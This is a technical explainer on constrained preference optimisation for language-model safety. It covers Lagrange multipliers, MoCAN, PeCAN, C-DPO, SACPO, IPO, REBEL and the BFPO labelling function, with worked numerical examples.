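|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 1.785 | 25.0% | 54.8% | 20.2% | −0.785 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | −2 | −1 |

The gap between the unsafe and the safe answer is +1 without the constraint and −0.785 with it. A supervised method that aims for the constrained solution must therefore train the policy to favour the safe answer, although annotators find it less helpful. The gap between the unsafe answer and the refusal shrinks but stays positive, so at a limit of 25% the best policy still gives the unsafe answer slightly more often than it refuses.

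The same calculation works for any pair. If $y_1$ is the more helpful response and $y_2$ the other,

$$h_{\pi_{\lambda^*}}(y_1,y_2) = \frac{\big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big] - \lambda^*\big[c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big]}{\beta}.$$

The sign flips when λ times the cost gap exceeds the reward gap. In the example, the unsafe answer ranks below the safe one when λ is above 1, which corresponds to limits below 42.2%. It ranks below the refusal only when λ is above 2, which corresponds to limits below 21.2%. With yes-or-no costs, two responses with the same safety label have no cost gap, so their target depends only on helpfulness. With graded costs, the sign can also flip between two unsafe responses.

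The correct target for a pair also depends on the other prompts, because all prompts share one multiplier. Suppose half of the prompts are like the one above and the other half have only safe responses. The policy can now give the unsafe answer to half of the risky prompts and still keep the average within 25%. The multiplier falls to 0.687 and the gap between the unsafe and the safe answer rises to +0.313, so the unsafe answer should now win the pair, which the safe answer should have won before the harmless prompts were added.

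### Finding the multiplier without training a model

In the example, a line of algebra gives the multiplier. For a real dataset, finding it takes a numerical search, which would take a lot of compute if the developer had to train a new policy for every candidate λ. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this retraining by writing the dual function in closed form.

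The derivation is short. Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives

$$r - \lambda c = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z_\lambda(x).$$

Averaging both sides over the policy's own responses turns the first term on the right into β times the KL divergence. The Lagrangian subtracts exactly that amount, which leaves only $\beta \log Z_\lambda(x)$ and the constant $\lambda b$:

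$$D(\lambda) = \lambda b + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The trained policy no longer appears in the expression, so a developer can estimate the sum from responses that the reference model generates and reuse the same scored responses for other limits and values of β.

The slope of $D$ at λ is $b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$, the amount by which the policy's expected cost is below the limit. The curvature of $D$ is the average variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative, so $D$ is convex. In the example, $D$ is 1.309 at λ = 0, 1.013 at λ = 1 and 1.059 at λ = 3. Its minimum is 0.949, at λ = 1.785, which matches the objective $J$ of the constrained policy.

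The optimal policy is unique because $J$ is strictly concave in the probabilities. The multiplier is also unique if the cost differs between responses to at least some prompts. For the multipliers to be unique when there are several safety constraints, Huang and colleagues require that no weighted combination of the costs is the same for all responses to each prompt. If a developer entered the same cost model twice, for instance, only the sum of the two multipliers would matter, so many pairs of values would give the same policy.

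Their theorem bounds the curvature by $G/\beta$, where $G$ is the largest absolute safety score, but the bound should be $G^2/\beta$ because the variance of the scores can be as large as $G^2$. For example, if scores of +10 and −10 are equally likely, $G$ is 10 and the variance is 100. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the bound with the square. The correction changes the step size that guarantees convergence but does not change the method.

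Latham and Moharrami also show how to limit the search. If some policy $\tilde\pi$ stays under the limit by an amount ρ, then

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{D(0) - J(\tilde\pi)}{\rho}.$$

In the example, a policy that always refuses has $J = -\ln 3$ and stays under the limit by 0.25, so the multiplier λ is at most 9.63. The average cost falls steadily as λ rises, so bisection between 0 and 9.63 will find λ.

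### One training run: MoCAN and PeCAN

Huang and colleagues first minimize $D$ to find the multiplier, then train the language model once on the combined reward. They state the constraint as a margin, a required improvement in average safety over the reference policy, instead of an absolute limit. Their safety score is the cost with its sign reversed.

MoCAN, the version for developers who already have a reward model and a cost model, works as follows:

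1. The reference model generates many responses to each prompt, and the two models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the code gives each response a weight proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. The weighted average cost estimates what the trained policy's cost would be at that price.
3. Gradient descent adjusts λ until this estimate meets the requirement, without letting λ fall below zero.
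4. For each training pair, the code draws a winner at random. Response $y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in combined reward.
5. The language model trains on these artificial preferences with the DPO loss.

Because step 4 draws the winner of each comparison at random, how often each answer wins reflects the size of the gap. At the optimal multiplier in the example, the unsafe answer wins 31% of its comparisons with the safe one, and the DPO loss over many such draws is lowest at a gap of −0.785.

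To test the first stage, Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, predicted the safety improvement at eight values of λ, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model at each value. Six of the eight predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval for the measured improvement. At λ = 0.75, for example, the prediction was 2.82 and the interval ran from 2.49 to 3.07. In the other two cases, the model was safer than predicted. The same cost model produced the predictions and the measurements, so the test shows that the optimization works but not that the cost model measures harm accurately.

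Raising λ also had diminishing returns. Increasing it from 0.10 to 0.75 raised the predicted improvement by 4.24, while increasing it from 0.75 to 2.0 added only 2.57. This fits the variance formula, because once most responses are safe, their costs vary less and raising λ further has less effect.

The estimate of λ depends more on the number of responses per prompt than on the number of prompts. It settled at around 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because reweighting can only shift probability among the sampled responses. If a small sample contains few safe responses, the estimated cost stays high and the search raises λ to compensate.

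Errors in the reward and cost models carry over into the trained policy. Huang and colleagues give upper bounds on the resulting loss in the objective and violation of the constraint. Both bounds are proportional to those errors, measured on the reference model's responses, and the factor of proportionality grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

PeCAN is the version for developers who have only preference labels. It first trains two models with DPO, one on the helpfulness labels ($\pi_r$) and one on the safety labels ($\pi_s$). If both fit their data, $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the reward and $\beta\log(\pi_s/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the safety score, each up to a term that depends only on the prompt. For a required margin $m$, the first stage then minimizes

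$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \lambda\Big[\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + d - \frac{m}{\beta}\Big]\right)\right]$$

over λ ≥ 0, where $d$ is the KL divergence from $\pi_s$ to the reference, averaged over the reference model's responses. The second stage draws artificial preferences from the two log ratios and trains a third model.

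PeCAN depends on the margin form of the constraint. Comparisons alone can show whether one policy is safer on average than another, because the unknown prompt terms cancel, but they don't fix the zero point that an absolute limit needs. Huang and colleagues call the margin and absolute forms mathematically equivalent, but converting one into the other requires knowing the reference model's average cost on a scale with a meaningful zero. Latham and Moharrami say this explicitly and treat a requirement relative to the reference as a different constraint. A developer using PeCAN can therefore require a given improvement over the reference model, but not an average cost below zero in Safe RLHF's sense.

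PeCAN performed slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two preliminary models, whose log ratios measured helpfulness and safety inaccurately.

### Retraining at every price: C-DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun's Constrained DPO (C-DPO) searches for the multiplier by training a new policy at each step. It needs a reward model and a cost model, which score every response in the dataset once at the start. Each round then has four steps:

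1. The code relabels every pair according to $r - \lambda c$ at the current λ.
2. DPO trains a policy on the new labels.
3. That policy answers 1,000 prompts four times each, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The code changes λ by a learning rate times the average cost in excess of the limit.

This is gradient descent on the same dual function, but C-DPO estimates the slope from newly trained policies, whereas MoCAN reweights old samples. Safe RLHF avoids full retraining by alternating policy and λ updates, so λ changes before the policy has adjusted to it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) says it is an open question how to guarantee that the final policy from such updates converges, and proposes an optimistic variant of them.

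In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the limit was 0, λ started at 0.5 and the learning rate was 0.04, so an average cost of 5 would have raised λ by 0.2. Over 15 rounds, λ settled near 0.4. On test prompts, the model trained at λ = 0.4 had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58. At λ = 1, the reward was 2.90 and the cost was −9.47. Both models met the limit, but training at λ = 1 lowered the reward by 1.36 and made the model safer than the constraint required.

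The optimal multiplier is optimal only for the constraint the developer wrote down, so λ = 0.4 isn't necessarily the better choice for users. In the paper's sample responses to a request for help smuggling goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model gives a plan for doing it, while the λ = 1 model explains how to import goods legally. Costs at λ = 0.4 also varied widely around their average, which leaves room for safety compensation.

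C-DPO's published update departs from the duality argument by letting λ go below zero, as Huang and colleagues point out. In the three-response example with a limit of 80%, the unconstrained policy gives unsafe answers 66.5% of the time, so it already complies and the correct multiplier is 0. The unrestricted update would continue to λ = −0.70, where the combined reward rewards unsafe answers enough that the policy gives them exactly 80% of the time.

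The other departure is in the labels. Liu and colleagues prove that C-DPO matches the reinforcement-learning problem when the code draws winners at random, as MoCAN does. But to save computation, their code always picks the response with the higher combined reward, which keeps the order of the responses but discards the size of the gaps between their rewards. In the example, every λ between 1 and 2 ranks the safe answer first, the unsafe answer second and the refusal last, so λ values of 1.1 and 1.9 would produce identical training data. The final λ of 0.4 is therefore the weight at which this particular training procedure met the limit, and it may differ from the multiplier of the constrained problem.

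### One objective after the other: SACPO

Wachi and colleagues' method, Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization (SACPO), uses the fact that exponentials multiply:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda^* c)/\beta} = \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)\,e^{-\lambda^* c/\beta}.$$

The bracket on the right is, up to rescaling, the policy that training on helpfulness alone would produce. So a developer can run DPO on the helpfulness data with coefficient $\beta$, then run it again on the safety data, using the policy from the first run as the reference and $\beta/\lambda^*$ as the coefficient. A larger weight $\lambda^*$ on cost therefore means a smaller coefficient in the second run.

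In the example, the first run gives probabilities of 66.5% for the unsafe answer, 24.5% for the safe answer and 9.0% for the refusal. The second run uses a coefficient of 1/1.785 = 0.56 and multiplies the weight of the unsafe answer by $e^{-1.785} = 0.168$. After rescaling, the probabilities are 25.0%, 54.8% and 20.2%, matching the direct solution. In theory, the order of the two runs makes no difference. Wachi and colleagues found broadly similar results in both orders, except for a clear gap at the smallest coefficient, which they could not definitively explain.

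Because the steps are separate, the two datasets don't have to share prompts, and each step can use a different loss. One variant used KTO for helpfulness and DPO for safety. KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. This variant worked well, but using KTO for the safety step did much worse. A developer can also start from a public model already trained for helpfulness, provided that the KL coefficient used in that training is known.

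SACPO doesn't find the multiplier λ, which Wachi and colleagues list as an unresolved issue. They tried a range of values for β/λ. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, trains one model with a deliberately large λ and averages its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model. If this also averaged the models' log probabilities, with a share $q$ from the large-λ model and $1-q$ from the other, the merged model would, after rescaling, be the optimal policy for a multiplier of $q$ times the large λ. For a neural network, averaging weights only approximates this, so the developer still has to measure the safety of the merged model.

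| Method | What it needs | Language-model training runs | Source of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | Reward model, cost model, scored reference responses | 1 | Dual function |
| PeCAN | Helpfulness and safety preferences, reference responses | 3 | Dual function |
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model | 1 per value of λ (15 rounds in the experiment) | Measured cost of each trained policy |
| SACPO | A helpfulness dataset and a safety dataset | 2 | Chosen by the developer |

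### When the weight is a guess

Huang and colleagues warn that training at an arbitrary λ need not solve the constrained problem, and Wachi and colleagues call this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". If λ is too low, the model exceeds the limit on unsafe answers. In the example, λ = 1 gives 42.2% unsafe answers, above the maximum of 25%. Setting λ too high sacrifices helpfulness unnecessarily. With λ = 3, unsafe answers fall to 9.0%, but the objective $J$ falls from 0.949 to 0.579.

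The duality argument also limits how much a high guess can cost. If a policy trained at λ meets the limit, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\lambda) \le \lambda\,\big(b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the constrained optimum. At λ = 3 the bound is 3 × 0.16 = 0.48, compared with an actual loss of 0.37. Latham and Moharrami prove a version that allows for errors in the estimated rewards. A developer can compute the right-hand side from the finished model's average cost, without knowing the optimal multiplier.

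Guessing λ becomes riskier as β shrinks, because the policy depends on λ/β. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the optimal multiplier in the example is 1.110. A guess of 1.0 then gives 50% unsafe answers, and a guess of 1.2 gives 12%. The earlier value of 1.785 would give 0.04%, so a multiplier tuned at one KL coefficient is of little use at another. Wachi and colleagues' bounds on lost reward and excess cost grow exponentially with the error in λ divided by β.

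Without the KL penalty (β = 0), even the right weight λ would not be enough to single out the constrained solution. In the example, the best policy always gives the unsafe answer when λ is below 1 and always gives the safe answer when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the two answers tie, so every mixture of them earns the same combined reward, including the constrained solution, which gives 25% unsafe answers. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy is unique at every weight, and its average cost changes gradually as the weight changes.

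With the penalty in place, the optimal policy for a guessed weight still solves some constrained problem exactly, as the first inequality in this section showed. For example, the policy at λ = 3 is the best one for a limit of 9.0%. A developer who fixes λ in advance therefore chooses a limit without knowing its value, and can find that value by measuring the optimal policy's average cost on the same distribution of prompts.

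## Fitting the log-ratio gap to a number

DPO treats each preference pair as a classification problem. Its loss depends on how well the policy's log-ratio gap $h$ predicts which response annotators preferred. If they all choose the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only disagreement among them keeps the gap finite.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when annotators unanimously prefer one response in a pair, the optimal policy never produces the other, whatever the value of the KL coefficient β. Unanimous labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues argue that this affects reinforcement learning less in practice because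 developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

Alternatively, the developer can use regression, giving each pair a target $t$ and minimizing the squared error $(h - t)^2$, which grows again if the gap $h$ overshoots $t$. For a policy that maximizes a reward $r$ under the KL penalty, the right target is $(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta$. Preference data contain no rewards, so the developer has to get the target from another source.

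### A win rate in place of a reward

Azar and colleagues use the probability of winning a comparison. Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that a random annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ for a given prompt, and let the sampling distribution μ be the fixed distribution that supplied the compared responses. The win rate of $y$ is its average chance of beating a response from μ:

$$q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big].$$

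Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), aims to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[q(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is the usual KL-regularized objective with the win rate as the reward, so the solution has the usual form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}, \qquad h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{q(y)-q(y')}{\beta}.$$

The derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, and since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the optimal gap can't exceed 1/β.

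IPO is a special case of a more general objective, which applies an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. If that function is the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as for DPO and standard reinforcement learning. On the log-odds scale, raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 91%. IPO instead uses the identity function, from which it takes its name. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the first improvement counts for 0.9 percentage points and the second for 41.

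### From win rates to labels

A regression that used the win rates directly would minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y') - \frac{q(y)-q(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Nobody knows the win rates, so IPO replaces their difference with a single label $I$, which is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y') - \frac{I}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

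For an individual pair this looks wrong, because the average of $I$ is $p(y \succ y')$ and not $q(y) - q(y')$. But over all pairs, the two losses differ only by a constant that the policy doesn't affect. To see why, write $u(y) = \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, so that $h = u(y) - u(y')$, and expand both squares. The $h^2$ terms are identical, which leaves the products of $h$ with the targets. Leaving out the common factor of $1/\beta$, these are

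$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(y)-u(y'))(q(y)-q(y'))\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[uq] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2q-1)u\big],$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(y)-u(y'))\,I\big] = \mathbb{E}[uq] - \mathbb{E}[u(1-q)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(2q-1)u\big].$$

The first line holds because the two responses are independent draws from μ and the average win rate is one half. The second holds because the average label is $q(y)$ given the first response $y$, and $1-q(y')$ given the second response $y'$.

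Each recorded preference can enter this loss twice, once with the winner first and a label of 1, and once with the loser first and a label of 0. With $h = h_\pi(y_w,y_l)$, the average of the two errors is

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

Dropping the constant gives the loss that developers use in practice:

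$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

### What the labels average to

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Measured always as $y_1$ over $y_2$, the gap has a target of $+1/(2\beta)$ for 80% of the labels and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the other 20%. Squared error is lowest at the mean of the targets, which is

$$0.8\cdot\frac{1}{2\beta} - 0.2\cdot\frac{1}{2\beta} = \frac{0.3}{\beta}.$$

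The win rates give the same answer. If the dataset contains the two responses equally often, the win rates are 0.65 for $y_1$ and 0.35 for $y_2$. The table compares IPO with DPO at β = 1, for a reference policy that gives each response probability 0.5.

| Annotators preferring $y_1$ | IPO gap | Probability of $y_1$ under IPO | DPO gap | Probability of $y_1$ under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
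| 80% | 0.3 | 57.4% | 1.386 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.49 | 62.0% | 4.595 | 99% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 62.2% | no finite value | 100% |

With unanimous labels, β still controls how far an IPO policy moves from the reference. The probability of $y_1$ is 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 51.2% at β = 10, while DPO's optimum stays at 100%. Azar and colleagues checked this by training a toy policy over three responses, with one label per pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top-ranked response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

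The averaging needs several labels for the same pair, or at least for similar pairs. If a pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit it exactly, the gap goes to $1/(2\beta)$ regardless of how strongly people prefer one response. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for giving every pair this same target, which amounts to a reward gap of one half, or a 62% preference under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO therefore makes the gap too large for pairs with a weaker preference and too small for pairs with a stronger one.

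A small uniform target may also be too weak for safety training. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF. IPO made the models only marginally safer, though they stayed helpful and rarely refused harmless requests. DPO and SafeDPO made them much safer but caused more needless refusals. Each method ran at its published default settings, so a smaller β might have changed IPO's result.

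### What the uniqueness theorem needs

Azar and colleagues prove that the regression on win rates has exactly one minimum, the KL-regularized optimum $\pi^*$. In terms of the policy's logits $s(y)$, the unnormalized log probabilities, the squared terms of the loss are

$$\sum_{y,y'} \mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)^2$$

and the rest is linear or constant. The loss is therefore convex, and it is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. The argument rests on three conditions.

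The theorem assumes that both responses are drawn independently from a sampling distribution that stays fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues restate it for BFPO with pairs drawn from the policy being trained. The weights μ(y)μ(y′) then become π(y)π(y′), which change with the logits, so the loss is no longer quadratic and the convexity argument doesn't carry over as it stands.

The sampling distribution, the reference policy and the candidate policies must also give positive probability to the same responses. Suppose the reference policy can produce three responses but the dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, with an 80% preference for $y_1$. At β = 1 and with a uniform reference, the loss is minimized whenever $y_1$ is 1.35 times as likely as $y_2$, regardless of the probability of $y_3$. A policy that never gives $y_3$ and one that gives it 90% of the time can therefore have the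 same minimal loss, even if $y_3$ is unsafe.

Finally, the policy class has to contain $\pi^*$. The proof makes the stronger assumption that every logit can vary freely. A neural network's shared weights don't allow this, so training can stop at a policy other than $\pi^*$.

Even when all three conditions hold, the solution depends on μ, because the win rates do. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. If the dataset contains the three responses equally often, A has a win rate of 0.533 and B has one of 0.633. IPO then favours B over A relative to the reference, although a majority prefers A to each alternative. IPO orders A and B correctly only if C makes up less than one ninth of the sampled responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed μ there are preferences for which IPO makes this kind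 of mistake.

They also prove that the order is always correct under the Bradley-Terry model, although the sizes of the gaps still vary with μ. DPO can also make such mistakes when preferences don't follow that model. In a four-response example from Azar and colleagues, IPO at β = 0.1 picks the response that beats each of the others, while DPO picks one that loses to two of the others but beats the third 99% of the time.

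### Two tests for a proposed target

A developer can also set targets directly, for example with a rule based on safety labels. Before training, two checks show whether any reward function could have produced those targets.

The target must change sign when the pair is reversed, because $h(y_2,y_1) = -h(y_1,y_2)$. A rule that sets the target to 1 if the first response is safe and 0 otherwise violates this requirement. Two safe responses get a target of 1 in either order, but the gap cannot be 1 in both. If both orders are equally common, the regression fits half the difference between the two targets, $\tfrac12[t(y_1,y_2) - t(y_2,y_1)]$, which is 0 for two safe responses.

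IPO's raw labels fail this test because the target is $1/\beta$ in one order and 0 in the other. The loss Azar and colleagues derive averages over both orders, and its exact solution is the midpoint, $1/(2\beta)$. This gives targets of $\pm 1/(2\beta)$, which pass the test. Zhang and colleagues object that the midpoint is optimal for neither order, but that is true only when each order is considered on its own.

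Targets must also add up around a triangle of responses:

$$t(y_1,y_2) + t(y_2,y_3) + t(y_3,y_1) = 0.$$

Differences between scores always satisfy this condition, since each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Conversely, if the targets satisfy it for every triangle, we can fix one response $y_0$, and the reward $r(y) = \beta\,t(y,y_0)$ reproduces every target. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) develops the condition for ranking problems in general.

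The earlier example with a 25% limit on unsafe answers passes at the optimal multiplier because its gaps add up to zero. They are −0.785 for the unsafe answer over the safe one, 1 for the safe answer over the refusal, and −0.215 for the refusal over the unsafe answer. If a developer keeps only the order of the three responses and uses IPO's constant target, which is 0.5 at β = 1, the sum becomes −0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5. No reward function fits these gaps, even though the ranking is consistent.

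Training then finds a least-squares compromise. Jiang and colleagues show that when all pairs are equally common, the best score for each response is its average target against all the responses, with the target against itself counted as zero. This gives 0.333 for the safe answer, 0 for the unsafe answer and −0.333 for the refusal. With the uniform reference policy, these scores give probabilities of 44.8%, 32.1% and 23.0%. The constant target therefore breaks the 25% limit even though every sign is correct.

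The same averaging explains why IPO recovers the win rates. The expected target for $y$ against $y'$ is $(2p(y \succ y')-1)/(2\beta)$, and its average over $y'$ is $(q(y)-\tfrac12)/\beta$, where $q(y)$ is the win rate of $y$. So the compromise is the exact solution when the reward is the win rate, though not for the combined reward that produced the ranking.

Jiang and colleagues use the remaining error to measure how far the scores can be trusted. For the consistent ranking above, the error is one ninth of the total squared size of the targets. If annotators instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all the average targets are zero, the error is 100% of that total, and the best policy is the unchanged reference.

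Some real preferences seem to contain such cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a preference model that adds a cyclic part to the usual reward gap. This addition improved a 2-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for preference models, by 1.23%. The gain is small, and the extra parameters may account for some of it.

If some pairs are missing from the dataset, checking triangles isn't enough to show that the targets are consistent. Four responses compared only in a ring form no triangle, but their targets must still add up to zero around the ring. A prompt with a single pair has no loop, so any target for that pair is consistent.

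### Measuring the target

A developer who has a reward model can measure the target instead of assigning it. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, do this in a reinforcement-learning loop. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates two responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The code then fits a new policy by minimizing

$$\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

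These targets pass both tests because they are differences between scores. A perfect fit for all responses gives the KL-regularized optimum for that round. But each round uses the previous policy as its reference, so three perfect rounds at β = 1 would move the model as far as one perfect round at β = 1/3.

Perfect fits are unrealistic, and Gao and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect ones. If the average squared error on the sampled pairs is at most ε in each of $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected reward within

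$$O\!\left(\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C\epsilon}\right)$$

of any chosen comparison policy. Here $C$ is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for a response and the sampling distribution's. If the comparison policy gives some response 1,000 times as often as the data do, the error term is about 32 times as large as at $C = 1$. If the data never contain that response, there is no bound, which is the counterpart of the support condition in IPO's theorem.

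REBEL's summarization experiments suggest that the size of the reward gap is useful information. The iterative DPO baseline also trained on newly generated pairs scored by a reward model, but it used the scores only to label the winner of each pair. With 2.8-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for iterative DPO and 67.4% for PPO. The methods also used different loss functions, so the use of gap sizes may not explain the whole improvement.

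To account for safety, a developer could replace $r$ with the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. With the optimal $\lambda$ and log-ratios measured against the original reference policy, an exact fit would then reproduce the constrained solution. This approach still needs a reward model, a cost model and a value for $\lambda$, whereas BFPO computes its targets from helpfulness and safety labels alone.

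## Signed targets from helpfulness and safety labels

BFPO keeps IPO's squared loss but gives different pairs different targets, some of them negative. A negative target trains the policy to favour the less helpful response more than the reference policy does. Each pair needs a label for which response is more helpful and a safety label for each response. The labelling function turns these labels into a number that sets the target, and its form comes from a ranking of four kinds of response.

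### The ranking

Zhang and colleagues rank safe and helpful responses first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones, and finally unsafe but helpful ones. They illustrate this with four responses about taking heroin. The best advises against it and suggests professional help, and the second only advises against it. The third mentions that injecting is the most common method, and the worst explains where to buy the drug.

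The order of the two unsafe kinds is questionable because a helpfulness label doesn't measure harm. The rationale is that complete instructions do more damage than vague ones, which is plausible for heroin. But suppose a user asks how to get back at a colleague, and one answer explains a spiteful but minor prank while the other is a muddled call for violence. Annotators would probably find the prank answer more helpful, and BFPO would then train the model towards the call for violence.

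PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of BFPO's safety data, also records which response in each pair is less harmful, but BFPO doesn't use that label. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a simple baseline that ranks pairs of safe responses by helpfulness and all other pairs by harmlessness. On all three base models tested, the baseline scored as more harmless than BFPO under the paper's cost model. This is only weak evidence against BFPO's ranking, because the paper's version of BFPO uses a DPO loss instead of the squared loss. The label value then sets the sign and size of the DPO coefficient, so a pair no longer has a finite target.

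Liang and colleagues also object that any predefined ranking can introduce bias and may not suit other uses. They train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, then combine the weight changes, which lets a developer adjust the balance without retraining.

*BSO* orders unsafe responses differently. Its reward is helpfulness minus a fixed penalty for being unsafe, so the more helpful of two unsafe responses still scores higher. But BSO's training procedure discards these pairs, because with a large penalty the best policy gives both responses almost no probability and their order hardly matters.

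Keeping pairs of unsafe responses also carries a risk. A target fixes only the gap between two responses, so the policy can reach a negative target by making the more helpful unsafe response less likely or the less helpful one more likely. Only comparisons with safe responses push the policy away from both. These unsafe pairs may be common, since even the "safer" response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair is often unsafe.

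### The labelling function

Let $s_h$ be 1 if the more helpful response $y_h$ is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and let $s_l$ be the same for the less helpful response $y_l$. The general labelling function and the loss are

$$g = B_3\,(B_1 s_h - s_l + B_2), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_{\pi_\theta}(y_h,y_l) - \frac{g}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The signed target is thus $g/\beta$. For training, Zhang and colleagues set $B_1 = 3$, $B_3 = 0.5$ and $B_2 = -2\alpha$, which gives

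$$g = \tfrac32 s_h - \tfrac12 s_l - \alpha.$$

Two yes-or-no labels allow four cases:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | $g$ | $g$ at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 − α | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 − α | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −α | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 − α | −1 |

At α = 0.5, a safe response should beat an unsafe one by 1, whichever is more helpful. The target for such a pair therefore depends only on the safety labels, which crowdworkers reproduce more reliably than helpfulness rankings. The target is $0.5/\beta$ for two safe responses, as in IPO, and $-0.5/\beta$ for two unsafe ones.

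The function does not measure degree. A trivial lapse and instructions for building a bomb both count as unsafe, and a slightly better answer gets the same target as a much better one.

### What the constants do

$B_1$ weights the safety of the more helpful response relative to that of the less helpful one. If $B_1$ were 1 and $B_2$ were 0, the safety terms for two safe responses would cancel and the target would be zero, so the model would learn nothing about helpfulness from them. Raising $B_1$ above 1 makes this target positive.

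**$B_2$** adds the same amount, $B_2B_3$, to all four values. With $B_2 = 0$, the target for two unsafe responses is zero, so the policy is trained to keep the reference policy's odds between them. The shift α equals $-B_2B_3$, so a positive α lowers the target of the more helpful response in every pair, even if that response is safe. This shift must lie between 0 and 1 to keep the target positive for two safe responses and negative for two unsafe ones.

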